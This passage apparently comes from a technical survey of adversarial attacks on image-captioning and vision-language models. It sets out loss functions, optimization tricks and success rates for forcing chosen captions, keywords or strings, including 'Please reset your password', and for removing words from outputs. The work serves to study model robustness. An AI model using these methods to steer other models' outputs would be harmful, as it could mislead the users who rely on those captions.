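They have a point about counting changed captions, but their own conclusion about grammar requires counting ungrammatical ones. They inferred from two ungrammatical captions that captioning models had not learned grammar very well. The strength of that inference depends on how often the attack produces ungrammatical text, and two examples provide little evidence of that. Even if the two were a random sample, a standard 95% confidence interval for the share of ungrammatical captions would run from 16% to 100%. Researchers also tend to choose striking examples for figures.

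Later work mostly replaced the count with a drop in some score. Li and colleagues also used a score within the attack, which tries many altered images and keeps those whose captions have the lowest BLEU. Because BLEU is low for both fluent but false captions and nonsense, the search does not select for one over the other. Li and colleagues reported success as the drop in BLEU and ROUGE.

For untargeted attacks, Sun and colleagues defined an "attack success rate" as

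(CIDEr before the attack − CIDEr after it) / CIDEr before the attack

Their result on COCO was 19.3%. An attack could get this figure by ruining about a fifth of the captions and leaving the rest alone, or by making all of them slightly worse, so despite its name, the measure is not the share of images on which the attack fooled the model. The result also depends heavily on the chosen score. For the attack by Silva and colleagues, the formula gives 94% with CIDEr but 47% with BLEU-1 for the same captions.

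### What recent papers report

Recent papers on attacks and defenses rely on the same kinds of scores. Silva and colleagues reported BLEU, METEOR, ROUGE, CIDEr and SPICE, as did *VEAttack* and *HQA-VLAttack* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2026). *HQA-VLAttack* made perturbations on one model and tested them on another. *Light as Deception* (2025), which describes an attack that changes the lighting in a photograph, adds NIQE to these five scores. NIQE measures the naturalness of the image, not of the caption.

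In *AirflowAttack*, Su, Han and colleagues (2026) attacked models that describe infrared aerial images. They measured caption quality with ROUGE-L and checked separately whether the models got the scene and the objects right. *VALD* (2026), which presents a defense, uses Sentence-BERT, a network that compares the meanings of two sentences. Sun and colleagues used CIDEr and the judge that ignores sentence structure.

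None of the caption scores in these seven works measures fluency. The seven include attacks on several current types of model, but they are a small sample, and other papers may measure it. For now, much of the evidence on fluency comes from the example captions printed in papers. Silva and colleagues, for instance, show five captions from the version of their attack described above. Four are fluent, and the fifth repeats "black and white image of a" until it breaks off. Even if these five were a random sample, the overall share of broken captions could be anywhere from under 1% to about 72%.

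## Attacks that dictate the whole caption

The most demanding targeted attack makes a model write a particular sentence word for word. Chen and colleagues developed an early example, Show-and-Fool, named after the Show and Tell model. They altered a photograph of a stop sign too faintly for a viewer to notice, and the model captioned it with the sentence they had chosen, "A brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed".

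### From a sentence to a loss

Ideally, the attacker would make the target sentence more probable than every other caption. There are too many captions to check, so the attacker instead raises the probability of the target. To do this, the attacker lowers L(S, I + δ), the teacher-forcing loss used in training, computed with the target S in place of a human caption and the altered image I + δ in place of the original.

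If this loss falls below ln 2, or about 0.69, the target has more than half of the total probability, so no other caption can be as probable. The attacker usually doesn't need a loss that low. The frisbee caption had a loss of about 4.2, and greedy decoding still produced it, because each of its words was the most probable one at its position. Some changes also lower the loss without affecting the output. Raising the probability of "a" from 0.90 to 0.99 lowers the loss by about 0.1, but the model would have written "a" anyway.

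Chen and colleagues therefore designed a second loss, which measures whether each target word has the highest logit at its position. Let zₜ(k) be the logit of token k at position t, computed with the target's earlier words as the preceding text. The margin loss is then

Σₜ max( −m, maxₖ≠Sₜ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Sₜ) )

The difference inside the brackets is the logit of the strongest rival minus the logit of the target word, so it is negative once the target word leads. The constant m is the confidence level, the lead at which the loss stops decreasing. Chen and colleagues set it to 1 in their main experiments. A lead of 1 makes the target word about 2.7 times as probable as its strongest rival.

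Suppose the photograph shows a desk and the target caption is "A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom", one of their targets. The table uses invented logits and m = 1 to show how an attack affects the caption's second and third words, "cat" and "laying".

| Stage | "cat" after "A" | Strongest rival | Term | "laying" after "A cat" | Strongest rival | Term | Sum |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 2.0 | desk, 7.0 | 5.0 | 5.5 | sitting, 6.0 | 0.5 | 5.5 |
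| Partway | 8.2 | desk, 6.0 | −1.0 | 5.8 | sitting, 6.0 | 0.2 | −0.8 |
| End | 8.0 | desk, 6.0 | −1.0 | 7.2 | sitting, 6.1 | −1.0 | −2.0 |

Partway through, "cat" leads "desk" by 2.2, but the loss counts only 1.0 of that. Pushing "cat" further ahead would not lower the loss, so the attack now works only on "laying", which is still 0.2 behind. If the attacker stopped here, greedy decoding would begin the caption "A cat sitting", even though the sum is already negative. At the end, both words lead by at least 1 and the sum cannot go any lower.

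Once every target word is the most probable at its position, greedy decoding must produce the target caption, because each word it picks gives the next step the preceding text that the loss assumed. Beam search may not produce the target, since a caption with a less probable opening can still score higher overall. The margin loss also leaves out the end token, so it does not directly make the model stop after the last target word. Whether the model stops there depends on the decoder's tendency to end a caption that is already complete.

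With the penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 size, the full attack minimizes

c × loss + ‖δ‖₂²

Chen and colleagues began with a weight of c = 1, repeatedly multiplied it by ten until the attack worked, and then narrowed the range. To keep the color values valid, they wrote the altered image as the hyperbolic tangent of freely adjustable numbers, which is always between −1 and 1, the brightness scale they used.

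### A term that is not constant

On the way to the margin loss, Chen and colleagues took a shortcut that turned out to be wrong. Inserting the softmax formula into the log probability of the target gives

log P(S | I + δ) = Σₜ zₜ(Sₜ) − Σₜ log Σₖ exp zₜ(k)

They treated the second sum, the normalizer, as a constant. If it were constant, an attacker could maximize the probability by maximizing the target's logits. Xu and colleagues pointed out that the normalizer depends on the perturbation, because it contains the logits of all the words, which all change with the image.

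An attack that only maximizes the logits of the target words can make those words less likely, because the logits of other words may rise more. Suppose the vocabulary has only two words, the target "cat" with a logit of 2 and "desk" with a logit of 7. The probability of "cat" is then 0.0067. If a perturbation raises the logits to 5 and 12, the probability of "cat" falls to 0.0009, even though its logit has risen by 3.

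The mistake does not affect the margin loss. All words at a position share the same normalizer, so it cancels in the difference between two words' log probabilities. Chen and colleagues obtained their main results with the margin loss, so the correction does not change them.

They also chose logits because the derivative of a softmax probability almost vanishes when the probability is near 0 or 1. This leaves the attacker with little guidance, particularly against defenses that push probabilities to these extremes. But the argument applies to the probability, not to its logarithm. The derivative of log p with respect to the word's own logit is 1 − p, which is close to 1 for a very improbable word. The logarithm causes trouble mainly if the computer rounds a tiny probability to zero. On the undefended Show and Tell model, the two losses worked about equally well.

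### Results on recurrent models

Chen and colleagues attacked 1,000 COCO photographs. The target for each was the model's caption for another, randomly chosen photograph. The attack reproduced the target caption exactly for 95.8% of the images with the margin loss and 95.4% with the likelihood loss. Successful perturbations with the margin loss had an average ℓ2 size of 2.21, or about 1.1 on a brightness scale from 0 to 1. Spread evenly over a 299-by-299-pixel image, the input size of Show and Tell's encoder, a perturbation of that size would change each color value by about half a brightness level out of 255.

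Xu and colleagues later compared several losses on one checkpoint (a saved set of trained parameters) of the Show and Tell model, using 1,000 images with five target captions each. Their own main attack maximized the likelihood of the target. Another maximized the margin between the target and the best rival caption, scoring each caption as a whole. Successful captions match the target word for word, so the paper's average scores can be used to work out how many words the failed captions got right.

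| What the attack maximized | Exact matches | Average ℓ2 size | Words in the right position in failed captions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Logits of the target words | 52.3% | 1.52 | 42% |
| Word-by-word margin | 65.9% | 1.74 | 42% |
| Likelihood of the caption | 71.3% | 2.35 | 63% |
| Whole-caption margin | 50.0% | 4.79 | 47% |

The low score for maximizing logits is expected, given the error in the derivation. Otherwise the ranking is weak evidence about which loss is best, as Xu and colleagues cautioned. They ran the word-by-word margin with a constant of 10,000, the default in the published code. If this constant is the confidence level, as it appears to be, no word could reach the required lead, and the attack kept optimizing words that already ranked first. They also used one fixed weight for the penalty, whereas Chen and colleagues searched for a weight for each image. These two differences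 may explain much of the drop from 95.8% to 65.9%.

The word-by-word margin compares a rival word with the target word only after the target caption's opening words, although a rival caption may begin differently. The whole-caption margin was meant to fix this weakness, but in this test it had the lowest success rate and needed the largest perturbations.

The attack's success depended more on the captioning model than on the loss. With the likelihood attack, Xu and colleagues got exact matches for 99.3% of the 5,000 targets on Show, Attend and Tell, but only 44.0% on their own trained copy of Show and Tell. They attribute the gap to how the image features enter the decoder. Show and Tell receives them only once, so their influence on later words has to pass through the decoder's memory, whereas Show, Attend and Tell receives them at every step. Consistent with this, the success rate for Show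 and Tell fell with each later position in the caption. But the design cannot be the only cause, since the same attack reached 71.3% on the other checkpoint of Show and Tell.

### Why these captions are fluent

The successful captions were fluent because the target captions were fluent. Chen and colleagues chose targets from the captions the model ordinarily produces, reasoning that a captioning model can write only the kinds of sentence it learned from its training captions. Xu and colleagues chose their targets the same way for their main experiments. They had much less success in a small test with unusual sentence styles, such as the passive.

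The model can produce every such target caption because it already does so for at least one image, the photograph that the caption originally described. The attacker only has to find another image that produces the same caption and is close to the starting photograph. A success rate of 95.8% therefore measures the attacker's control over the decoder, not whether grammar survives an attack, since the attacker supplied the grammar along with the words.

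Captions that the attacker did not choose are more informative. For the altered stop sign, the model's second and third most probable captions were "A brown teddy bear sitting on top of a bed" and "A large brown teddy bear laying on top of a bed". The loss did not include these sentences. The perturbation seems to have given the image features much like those of a teddy bear on a bed, which made similar captions probable along with the target. In another example, the target was "A black and white photo of a group of people", and the third caption was "A black and white photo of a black and white horse". This is clumsy but grammatical, and no worse than "a bedroom with a bed and a bed", which a recurrent model generated for an unaltered photograph.

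Chen and colleagues also gave images altered for Show and Tell to Show, Attend and Tell, which had played no part in the attack.

| Target, written exactly by Show and Tell | Caption by Show, Attend and Tell |
|---|---|
| A man riding a wave on top of a surfboard | A man on a surfboard in the air |
| A cat laying in a sink in a bathroom | A cat is sitting in a bathroom sink |
| A black cat laying on top of a suitcase | A black and white cat sitting on a bed with a bag of luggage |
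| A pizza sitting on top of a white plate | A white and white slice of pizza on a table |

The second model mostly paraphrased the target. The only odd phrase is "white and white", in an otherwise sound sentence. These are hand-picked examples of strong transfer, with perturbations several times larger than the average in the main experiment, so they don't show how often such captions are fluent.

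### Large language models and longer targets

The loss changed little when researchers began attacking large models. Schlarmann and Hein minimized the negative log probability of the target under teacher forcing, as in the likelihood version of Show-and-Fool, but replaced the penalty on the perturbation's size with a fixed budget. Malik, Naseer and Khan (2026), in *Investigating Adversarial Robustness of Multi-modal Large Language Models*, still define targeted attacks on LLaVA this way.

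Schlarmann and Hein tried two targets on OpenFlamingo, "Please reset your password" and "A person suffers severe side effects after vaccination". In the zero-shot setting, the model received only the image to caption. In the four-shot setting, it also received four example images with captions, and the attacker could alter the main image alone or all five. The table gives the share of outputs that contained the full target.

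| Target | Setting | Budget 1/255 | Budget 4/255 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Password, 4 words | Zero-shot | 51.7% | 100% |
| | Four-shot, main image altered | 53.2% | 100% |
| | Four-shot, all images altered | 86.0% | 100% |
| Vaccination, 8 words | Zero-shot | 4.0% | 83.8% |
| | Four-shot, main image altered | 4.3% | 89.3% |
| | Four-shot, all images altered | 23.2% | 100% |

In the zero-shot setting, the longer sentence was about 13 times harder to force with the smaller budget, but quadrupling the budget removed most of the difference. Giving the attacker five images to alter instead of one also helped. Both results are consistent with longer texts requiring more control over the input. However, the two sentences also differ in subject and in how likely the model is to write them, so comparing them does not isolate the effect of length.

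The success rates also depend on how many steps the attacker runs. In a test on 100 images with the smaller budget, the attack succeeded on 12% after 100 steps, 56% after 500 and 83% after 5,000. The results in the table come from 500 steps, the most that Schlarmann and Hein could run at that scale, so they probably understate what an attacker could achieve. Spoiling a caption takes far fewer steps. Ten steps of the untargeted attack cut the CIDEr score to 38.6, less than half its usual level.

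Neither target resembles OpenFlamingo's ordinary captions, and the one about the password is not a description. A small decoder trained only on COCO captions might be unable to produce that sentence. OpenFlamingo's language model was trained on a much wider range of text, so the attacker can choose from many more fluent sentences.

### Exact strings on later models

Wang, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Attention! Your Vision Language Model Could Be Maliciously Manipulated*, attacked four open vision-language models: LLaVA, Phi-3, Qwen2-VL and DeepSeek-VL. They tested each model on 500 combinations of five prompts, ten images and ten target texts. They report an average success rate of 90.25%, but their results for each model and prompt, which range from 78% to 100%, average 90.75%.

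In one example, four models were given a photograph of pasta cooking and asked for a brief caption. Without the attack, each described the scene in its own words; LLaVA wrote "Boiling pasta with roasted garlic and cherry tomatoes." After the attack, all four wrote "Friends gathered around a pizza ready to enjoy a meal together." The method also worked with prompts that weren't requests for a caption. Asked about movement in a picture of a coin jar, all four wrote "Fashion-forward individual embracing rainy day chic."

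Wang and colleagues call string matching a suitable test of success for this task, but they also list instructions asking a GPT-4o judge to decide whether the target had manipulated the response. If the judge decided some of the cases, the average may include responses that were not exact copies.

Their first attempt used plain projected gradient descent and failed to dictate LLaVA's output. They offer two explanations. The probability of a sentence comes from a long chain of calculations, one for each token, so small errors in each step can leave the attack stuck at a poor solution. The projection also interrupts the smooth path that the gradient describes.

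To avoid the projection, they expressed each color value through a number z that can take any value:

x = lower limit + σ(z) × (upper limit − lower limit)

The sigmoid function σ turns any number into one between 0 and 1, so x always stays within the permitted range. For a color value of 120 and a budget of 4/255, the limits are 116 and 124. If z is 0, x is 120, and if z is 2, x is about 123. Chen and colleagues used the hyperbolic tangent similarly, but this method enforces the budget as well as the valid brightness range.

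The other change replaced the fixed-size steps with Adam, a common optimization method that Chen and colleagues had also used. Adam averages recent gradients (momentum), so one misleading gradient has less effect, and it adapts the step size for each value. Wang and colleagues tested the two changes separately on Phi-3.

| Version of the attack | Success rate | Average number of steps |
|---|---|---|
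| Neither change | 71% | 104 |
| Sigmoid only | 79% | 71 |
| Momentum only | 88% | 45 |
| Both | 96% | 26 |

Even without either change, the attack succeeded in most cases on Phi-3, so projected gradient steps can work against large models despite the failure on LLaVA. Schlarmann and Hein reached 100% success on OpenFlamingo with a version of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size and carries part of each step into the next. On Phi-3, lowering Adam's learning rate, which controls the size of its steps, from 0.1 to 0.001 cut the success rate from 90% to 10%. An attack may therefore fail because the search was poor, even if the model is not robust.

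Wang and colleagues also used their method to force gibberish, so that artists could stop models from describing their work. They used random token sequences as the targets for 874 Van Gogh paintings. With a budget of 4/255, between 78% and 90% of the responses, depending on the model, were unrelated to the request. In the printed example, all four models began with roughly the same two dozen characters, a mix of letters, digits and symbols. The attack that produced the grammatical sentence about pizza produced ungrammatical text here because the target was ungrammatical.

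### When the attack only partly succeeds

A partly successful attack is a better test of the decoder's own language, since the model has to supply some of the words. At the partway stage of the desk example, the model writes "A cat sitting" instead of "A cat laying", and from then on it continues a text that the loss did not cover. If its language prior is intact, it will probably finish the sentence normally.

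The scores from Show-and-Fool are consistent with this. For the 4.2% of images on which the margin loss failed, Chen and colleagues compared the model's five most probable captions with the target. At a penalty weight of 10, these captions scored 0.73 on BLEU-1 and 0.42 on BLEU-4. The captions that Show and Tell and Show, Attend and Tell produced for the same unaltered photographs scored 0.65 and 0.35 against each other. The failed captions were therefore about as close to their targets as two models' descriptions of the same scene, although using five captions may have raised their scores. A BLEU-4 of 0.42 also means that many four-word sequences matched the target, which would be unlikely if the captions were scrambled.

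Other failures are much further from the target. Xu and colleagues attacked Show, Attend and Tell with a higher penalty on the size of the perturbation. When the average ℓ2 size was 0.75, their likelihood attack succeeded on 41.3% of the targets, and only 29% of the words in the failed captions were in the right position. When the average size was 0.27, almost every attack failed and 20% of the words were in the right position. Some of these matches are coincidence, since most captions start with "a". Counting matches by position also cannot distinguish a paraphrase from an unrelated sentence.

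Parekh (2026) gives an example of a mixed caption in *CaptionFool*, which describes an attack on BLIP, a captioning model with a more modern decoder than Show and Tell's. Parekh computed a single perturbation intended to work on any image, confined it to a few small squares, and did not limit its strength there. Each target caption was "a picture of a" followed by a chosen word. With three of 577 squares altered and "bottle" as the target word, BLIP captioned one image "a person on a motorcycle with a bottle". The model used the target's noun in a fluent sentence of its own but omitted the rest of the target.

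With the gibberish targets, by contrast, the four models' responses diverged after the first two dozen characters, and each fell into a short repeating pattern. LLaVA, for instance, kept repeating "indini". This was probably because the attack had lost control of the output by then, and a string of random symbols gave the language model no sentence to complete.

None of these studies counted how many of the partly successful captions were grammatical. A newer study, *It Takes Little to Rewrite Perception* (2026), includes a language check, but not as a separate measure. Its attacks on Qwen3-VL, with budgets of up to 4/255, aim to make the model describe another picture rather than write a fixed string. A language model judged whether each response was linguistically valid and met the expectations of the question, so a response could fail because it was garbled or because it fluently described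 the wrong object.

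## Attacks that fix some words and leave the rest to the model

An attacker who dictates a whole caption also supplies its grammar. If the attacker asks only for "dog" and "frisbee", the decoder has to choose the other words and form a sentence, so this type of attack is a more natural test of fluency.

### Keywords in any position

Chen and colleagues adapted their margin loss to keywords. A keyword can go anywhere, so the new loss compares it with its strongest rival at every position and keeps the lowest result:

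Σⱼ minₜ max( −m, maxₖ≠Kⱼ zₜ(k) − zₜ(Kⱼ) )

Here Kⱼ is the j-th keyword, and m is again the lead at which the loss stops decreasing.

The minimum selects the position where the keyword's score is closest to that of the highest-scoring word, which is usually a place where the keyword already makes sense. "Frisbee" might score 2 below the top word after "playing with a" but 12 below it after "playing with a dog and", so the attack works on the first position. The loss therefore favors grammatical placements even though it contains no term for grammar.

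Two keywords can both come closest to winning at the same position. Suppose that after "A", the logits of "dog" and "cat" are 8.0 and 7.9, and all others are far lower. The term for "dog" is −0.1 and the term for "cat" is 0.1, so the loss is zero and both words seem almost in place, but only one of them can follow "A". While they compete for this position, their terms cannot sum to less than zero, whereas the terms of two keywords at separate positions can sum to −2 if m is 1.

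Chen and colleagues prevent this "keyword collision" with a gate. If another keyword already ranks first at a position, the gate replaces the term for that position with a very large number. Since "dog" ranks first after "A", the minimum for "cat" has to come from another position, perhaps the one after "A dog and a".

The logits also depend on the preceding text, and a keyword attack has no target sentence to use as that text. The attack therefore starts with the model's original caption, such as "A cake that is sitting on a table". After every five optimization steps, it runs the model on the altered image and uses the new caption instead. Otherwise, the attack would keep raising the logit for "frisbee" within a sentence about cake that the model might no longer produce.

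| Target | Success rate | Average ℓ2 size |
|---|---|---|
| One keyword | 97.1% | 1.59 |
| Two keywords | 97.5% | 2.36 |
| Three keywords | 96.0% | 2.63 |
| Whole caption | 95.8% | 2.21 |

When the attack failed to place all three keywords, it often placed some of them. With the largest weight on the loss, every failed caption contained at least one keyword and 59% contained two.

The printed captions are fluent. Each row below gives the subject of the unaltered photograph, the keywords and the caption that Show and Tell generated after the attack.

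| Photograph | Keywords | Caption after the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Cake | dog, cat, frisbee | A dog and a cat are playing with a frisbee |
| Clock | meat, white, topped | A white plate topped with broccoli and meat |
| Giraffe | soccer, group, playing | A group of young men playing a game of soccer |
| Bus | tub, bathroom, sink | A bathroom with a sink, toilet and tub |

The model added "broccoli" and "toilet", which the attacker had not specified, because they fit the scene, as it would for an ordinary photograph of a meal or a bathroom.

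But these keywords were fairly easy to combine, because Chen and colleagues took all the keywords for an image from one caption that the model had written for another image. At least one ordinary sentence therefore always contained them all. Unrelated keywords, such as "giraffe", "sink" and "surfboard", would have been a harder test.

### Words in fixed positions

Xu and colleagues fixed words at particular positions and left gaps at the others, as in "A bird is ___ over a ___ of water". They call the unspecified words latent. If O stands for the fixed words and H for the words in the gaps, the probability that the model writes the fixed words in their places is

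P(O | I + δ) = Σ_H P(O, H | I + δ)

The probability of the fixed words is a marginal probability, a sum over every way of filling the gaps. With a vocabulary of 10,000 words, three gaps allow 10¹² fillings, too many to add up. Xu and colleagues therefore used generalized expectation maximization, which alternates between estimating the words in the gaps and adjusting the perturbation. The method keeps only the three most probable words for each gap, which leaves 27 combinations for three gaps.

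Suppose the photograph shows a bus and the target is "A ___ eating grass". The table gives invented probabilities for three words that could fill the gap.

| Word in the gap | Probability after "A" | "eating" after it | "grass" after that | Product |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| bus | 0.60 | 0.001 | 0.10 | 0.00006 |
| man | 0.20 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.00004 |
| cow | 0.05 | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.0025 |

The method first gives each of the three candidate captions a weight. It then adjusts the image to raise the weighted average of the captions' log probabilities, minus a penalty for the size of the perturbation. It estimates the weights again with the new image and repeats the cycle up to 50 times.

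"Cow" accounts for 96% of the probability in the table because it fits the words that follow. But Xu and colleagues calculate the weights from only the words before the gap, so "bus" starts with 12 times the weight of "cow", and the first adjustment mostly makes "eating" more probable after "A bus". If later adjustments don't bring "cow" to the top, the model may write "A bus eating grass", which would count as a success.

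The method is still valid with this shortcut. For any choice of weights, the weighted average plus a term that depends only on the weights is a lower bound on the logarithm of the marginal probability, so raising the average raises the bound. The bound is looser when the weights ignore the words after the gap.

Xu and colleagues also adapted their whole-caption margin attack, which they call a structural support vector machine (SVM), to targets with gaps. The adapted attack fills the gaps from left to right, choosing a single word for each instead of averaging over three. It then increases the completed caption's margin over the strongest competing caption.

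### Gaps make the search harder

The table shows how often Show, Attend and Tell wrote every fixed word in its place.

| Target | Expectation maximization | Structural SVM |
|---|---|---|
| Whole caption | 99.3% | 98.1% |
| One gap | 91.5% | 91.3% |
| Two gaps | 75.9% | 84.7% |
| Three gaps | 56.0% | 75.3% |
| Three fixed words, the rest gaps | 89.2% | 70.8% |
| Two fixed words, the rest gaps | 86.2% | 73.1% |
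| One fixed word, the rest gaps | 89.1% | 85.0% |

Xu and colleagues attribute the fall from 99.3% to 56.0% to uncertainty about which word will fill each gap, which makes the fixed words after it harder to control. When only a few words are fixed, the uncertainty is greater but the attack has to produce fewer specific words, so the researchers found no clear trend.

The fall comes from failures of the search and does not show that the model is robust. Xu and colleagues made the targets with gaps by blanking out words in whole captions, so any image that produces a whole caption also satisfies every version of it with gaps. This means that suitable images existed for nearly all the targets, but the method often failed to find them. When it failed on targets with three gaps, the captions still had about 55% of the fixed words in the right place on average.

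The keyword attack has a milder version of the same problem. It needed larger perturbations to produce two or three keywords than to produce a whole caption, even though a whole caption would have contained the keywords.

The position of a fixed word also matters, because Show and Tell receives the image features only before the first word. The gradient for a later word must pass back through the decoder's memory, one step for each word in between. If each step preserved 80% of the gradient's strength, about 26% would remain after six steps.

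Both methods succeeded less often with later words, whether the target was a whole caption or a single word. Neither test isolates the path through the memory, because an early mistake in a whole caption can spoil the words after it, and a single target word late in the caption follows more unspecified words.

A comparison with Show, Attend and Tell, which receives image features at every step, is better evidence. Xu and colleagues' supplement reports results for a Show and Tell model with a ResNet-101 encoder, the same design they used in Show, Attend and Tell. Expectation maximization forced 34.3% of whole captions on this model, compared with 99.3% on Show, Attend and Tell. With three gaps, the rates were 19.6% and 56.0%. Replacing ResNet-101 with Inception-v3 raised Show and Tell's rates to 44.0% and 34.1%, so the encoder also affects the success rate.

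### What the model wrote in the gaps

The supplement by Xu and colleagues prints 24 captions from successful attacks with gaps, and 21 of them are grammatical. The other three are:

- "A small riding on a boat in a bathroom"
- "A small riding a small metal rail on a toilet"
- "A man is a in a street with a bus"

All three come from the 12 targets with only one to three fixed words. The 12 captions with most of their words fixed are grammatical, although "a tennis racket in a court" has the wrong preposition. These are selected examples, so they cannot show how often captions are ungrammatical. Xu and colleagues did not measure this, and Chen and colleagues did not measure it for the words around their keywords.

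The first broken caption shows how fixing a word's position can damage a sentence. The photograph showed a bathroom, and the attack fixed only the third word, "riding". The model began with "A small", which needs a noun, but the attack required "riding" there. A keyword attack could have placed "riding" later. After that word, the caption continues normally with "on a boat in a bathroom", so the decoder had kept at least part of its language prior.

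The caption "A man is a in a street with a bus" is harder to explain this way. The attacker fixed the fourth word, "a", which is fine after "A man is". The model chose the next word, "in", which breaks the sentence, so the perturbation also disturbed a word that the attacker had left open.

Other captions are grammatical but mix the target with the original photograph. For a picture of a plane and the fixed words "is holding", the model wrote "A small airplane is holding a red and yellow kite", as Xu and colleagues show in the main paper. For a picture of a double-decker bus, it wrote "A bird is sitting over a truck of water". The attack did not need to remove the vehicle from the second gap, and the earlier weights probably helped keep it there.

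The model's language prior can make an attack fail. For the target "A ___ of people playing ___ game of soccer", the model wrote "A small of people playing soccer in a field". Xu and colleagues explain that "playing soccer" is a common phrase, so the model put "soccer" in the second gap. "Game of soccer" was then an unlikely continuation, and the attack could not produce it. The prior gave the caption a normal ending but did not prevent the ungrammatical "A small of people".

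An attacker can also change one word of a caption and keep the rest. *Unrestricted Adversarial Examples via Semantic Manipulation* (2019) describes attacks that alter an image's colors or textures without a strict limit on the size of the change. In the printed examples, the attacks replace the caption's second word with "dog" or "bird". Replacing one noun with another usually leaves the grammar intact, so these examples test control over a word more than the decoder's ability to build a sentence.

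### Removing words

Attacks can also aim to keep a word out of the caption. If an attack removes "horse" from "A man riding a horse", the model has to name something else or restructure the caption, because "A man riding a" is not a complete phrase.

Ji, Sun and colleagues (2020), in *Attacking Image Captioning Towards Accuracy-Preserving Target Words Removal*, trained a generator to produce perturbations that remove target words from a caption. Its loss has terms for removing those words, keeping the rest of the caption accurate, and filtering the noise. On two captioning models, the attack removed 93.8% and 91.9% of the target words, with accuracies of 97.3% and 97.4% for the remaining content. Accuracy that high makes widespread gibberish unlikely, but it doesn't measure whether the captions are grammatical.

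*Hiding-in-Plain-Sight (HiPS) Attack on CLIP for Targetted Object Removal from Images* (2024) describes a later attack with a similar aim. The attack makes CLIP's output resemble its output for a scene without the chosen object, which removes the object from the captions of CLIP-Cap, a captioning model that uses CLIP.

In *CAPatch*, Zhang, Cheng and colleagues (2023) designed a visible patch that a person can print and wear on a jacket to hide from captioning systems. To suppress 11 words such as "man" and "girl", they optimized the patch to produce a complete replacement caption, for example "A bird is flying over a body of water". In simulations on three models, the patch hid the words in 86.0% of cases on average and produced the whole replacement caption in 80.1%. Because the attacker supplies the full sentence, this attack tests the model's own grammar only when the model produces some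 other caption.

The design of Zhang and colleagues' patch helps to explain why forced words often end up in fluent captions. They distinguish content words, such as "bird" and "flying", from function words, such as "of" and "the". Because the decoder relies more on the previous word than on the image when it generates function words, they made the patch attract the decoder's attention only for selected content words. When they made this effect too strong, the model produced "A bird is flying over a bird", which names the wrong object twice but is grammatical.

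The same happened with patches that Zhang and colleagues had designed only to fool an image classifier. A patch for the label "bird" changed "A horse is eating grass in a field" to "A horse is eating a large bird in the grass". The decoder fitted the bird into a grammatical but implausible sentence.

### One patch pattern for every image

For CaptionFool, the attack on BLIP, Parekh optimized the altered squares on 20 photographs and tested them on 50 others from COCO. Of the words that Parekh tried after "a picture of a", 11 were inoffensive. Parekh reports average success rates of 52% for these words with three squares altered, 84% with five and 94% with seven. (The rates for the individual words average only 46% with three squares.)

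Parekh says the 11 words do not appear in COCO's training captions. That cannot be right for "cake", because Show and Tell learned its words from COCO captions and wrote "A cake that is sitting on a table". Some of the other words, such as "embonpoint" (plumpness), are certainly rare.

Several of the targets are ungrammatical, so the results are more informative about language than they appear from Parekh's averages. "Bulbs" and "wires" are plural, "eschew" is a verb, "dough" does not normally follow "a", and "embonpoint" needs "an". The other six words, "balloon", "pillow", "mat", "bottle", "colonel" and "cake", fit the phrase.

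| Target words | Average success, three squares | Average success, seven squares |
|---|---|---|
| Six that fit after "a picture of a" | 64% | 97% |
| Five that do not | 23% | 92% |

With three squares, the attack forced the words that fit almost three times as often, but with seven the difference almost disappeared. This is consistent with a language prior that makes ungrammatical targets harder to force until the attack is strong enough to override it. Word rarity could also explain much of the difference, since "colonel" fits the phrase but the attack forced it only 22% of the time with three squares.

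BLIP did not always copy the template, as its caption about a motorcycle and a bottle showed. In a version of the attack that spread the changes over more of the picture, BLIP wrote "a balloon with a heart on it", which is also fluent. Parekh did not measure the fluency of any captions or report how they used "eschew" or "wires", so the 94% success rate for "eschew" could include both odd but grammatical sentences and ungrammatical ones.

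## Attacks that only push the model away from its caption

In an untargeted attack, the attacker takes a caption that suits the image and changes the image until the model assigns that caption a low probability. The attacker doesn't specify a replacement, so the words of the new caption, and any grammar it has, come from the model.

### What the loss leaves open

For a caption S and a budget ε, the attacker looks for the perturbation δ that makes the teacher-forcing loss as large as possible:

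maximize −Σₜ log P(Sₜ | S₁, …, Sₜ₋₁, I + δ), with ‖δ‖∞ ≤ ε

Schlarmann and Hein used this loss against OpenFlamingo, with one of the image's human-written captions as S. Xu and colleagues instead set S to the model's own caption for the unaltered image, and replaced the fixed budget with a penalty on the perturbation's ℓ2 norm. Malik and colleagues used the same loss both to attack and to defend LLaVA. In the defense, they altered each training image to raise the loss, then adjusted the model to lower it again.

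The attack's effect depends somewhat on whether S is the model's own caption or a human one. With greedy decoding, every word of the model's own caption ranks first at its position, so lowering the probability of any of them can change the output. A human caption often contains words the model would not have chosen, so the attack partly lowers the probability of words that were already improbable.

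Because the formula contains no replacement sentence, the loss can be equally high for a fluent false caption and for nonsense.

The attack also has no natural stopping point, because the logarithm of a probability has no lower limit. Lowering the probability of "frisbee" from 0.8 to 0.08 adds 2.3 to the loss and may already change the caption. Every further division by ten adds another 2.3, even once the model has stopped writing the word. The margin loss that Chen and colleagues designed for targeted attacks stops changing once each word has a large enough lead over the alternatives, but an untargeted attack continues until it reaches its limit on steps or perturbation size.

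Teacher forcing is also a problem because the loss keeps scoring later words as continuations of the original opening, even after the attack has changed that opening. Chen and colleagues avoided this in their keyword attack by regularly updating the preceding text, but the standard untargeted attack keeps the original caption throughout. The untargeted attack can still affect the later words of the new caption, because the decoder uses the same image features for both captions.

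An experiment in *VEAttack* suggests that this indirect effect is large. It attacked LLaVA-1.5 with APGD, a form of projected gradient descent that adjusts its own step size. Perturbations computed to lower the probability of a caption cut the CIDEr score from 115.5 to 13.1. Perturbations computed only to spoil the model's answers to questions about the images still cut the score to 58.5 with one set of questions and 43.8 with another.

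### How hard the attack pushes on each word

The gradient of the loss shows which words the attack affects first. Let p be the probability of the caption's word at some position, and pₖ the probability of any other word k. Raising the logit of the caption's word lowers the loss at a rate of 1 − p, and raising the logit of word k increases it at a rate of pₖ. The attack tries to increase the loss, so it pushes the caption's word down and the other words up, with the strongest upward push on the most probable of them.

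A content word with a probability of 0.3 gets a push of 0.7, which is 70 times stronger than the push of 0.01 on a function word with a probability of 0.99. The table applies this to the invented probabilities for "A man throwing a frisbee in a park". The last column shows how much the difference between the two logits has to change for the rival to become equally likely.

| Word | Probability | Push (1 − p) | Strongest rival | Shift needed |
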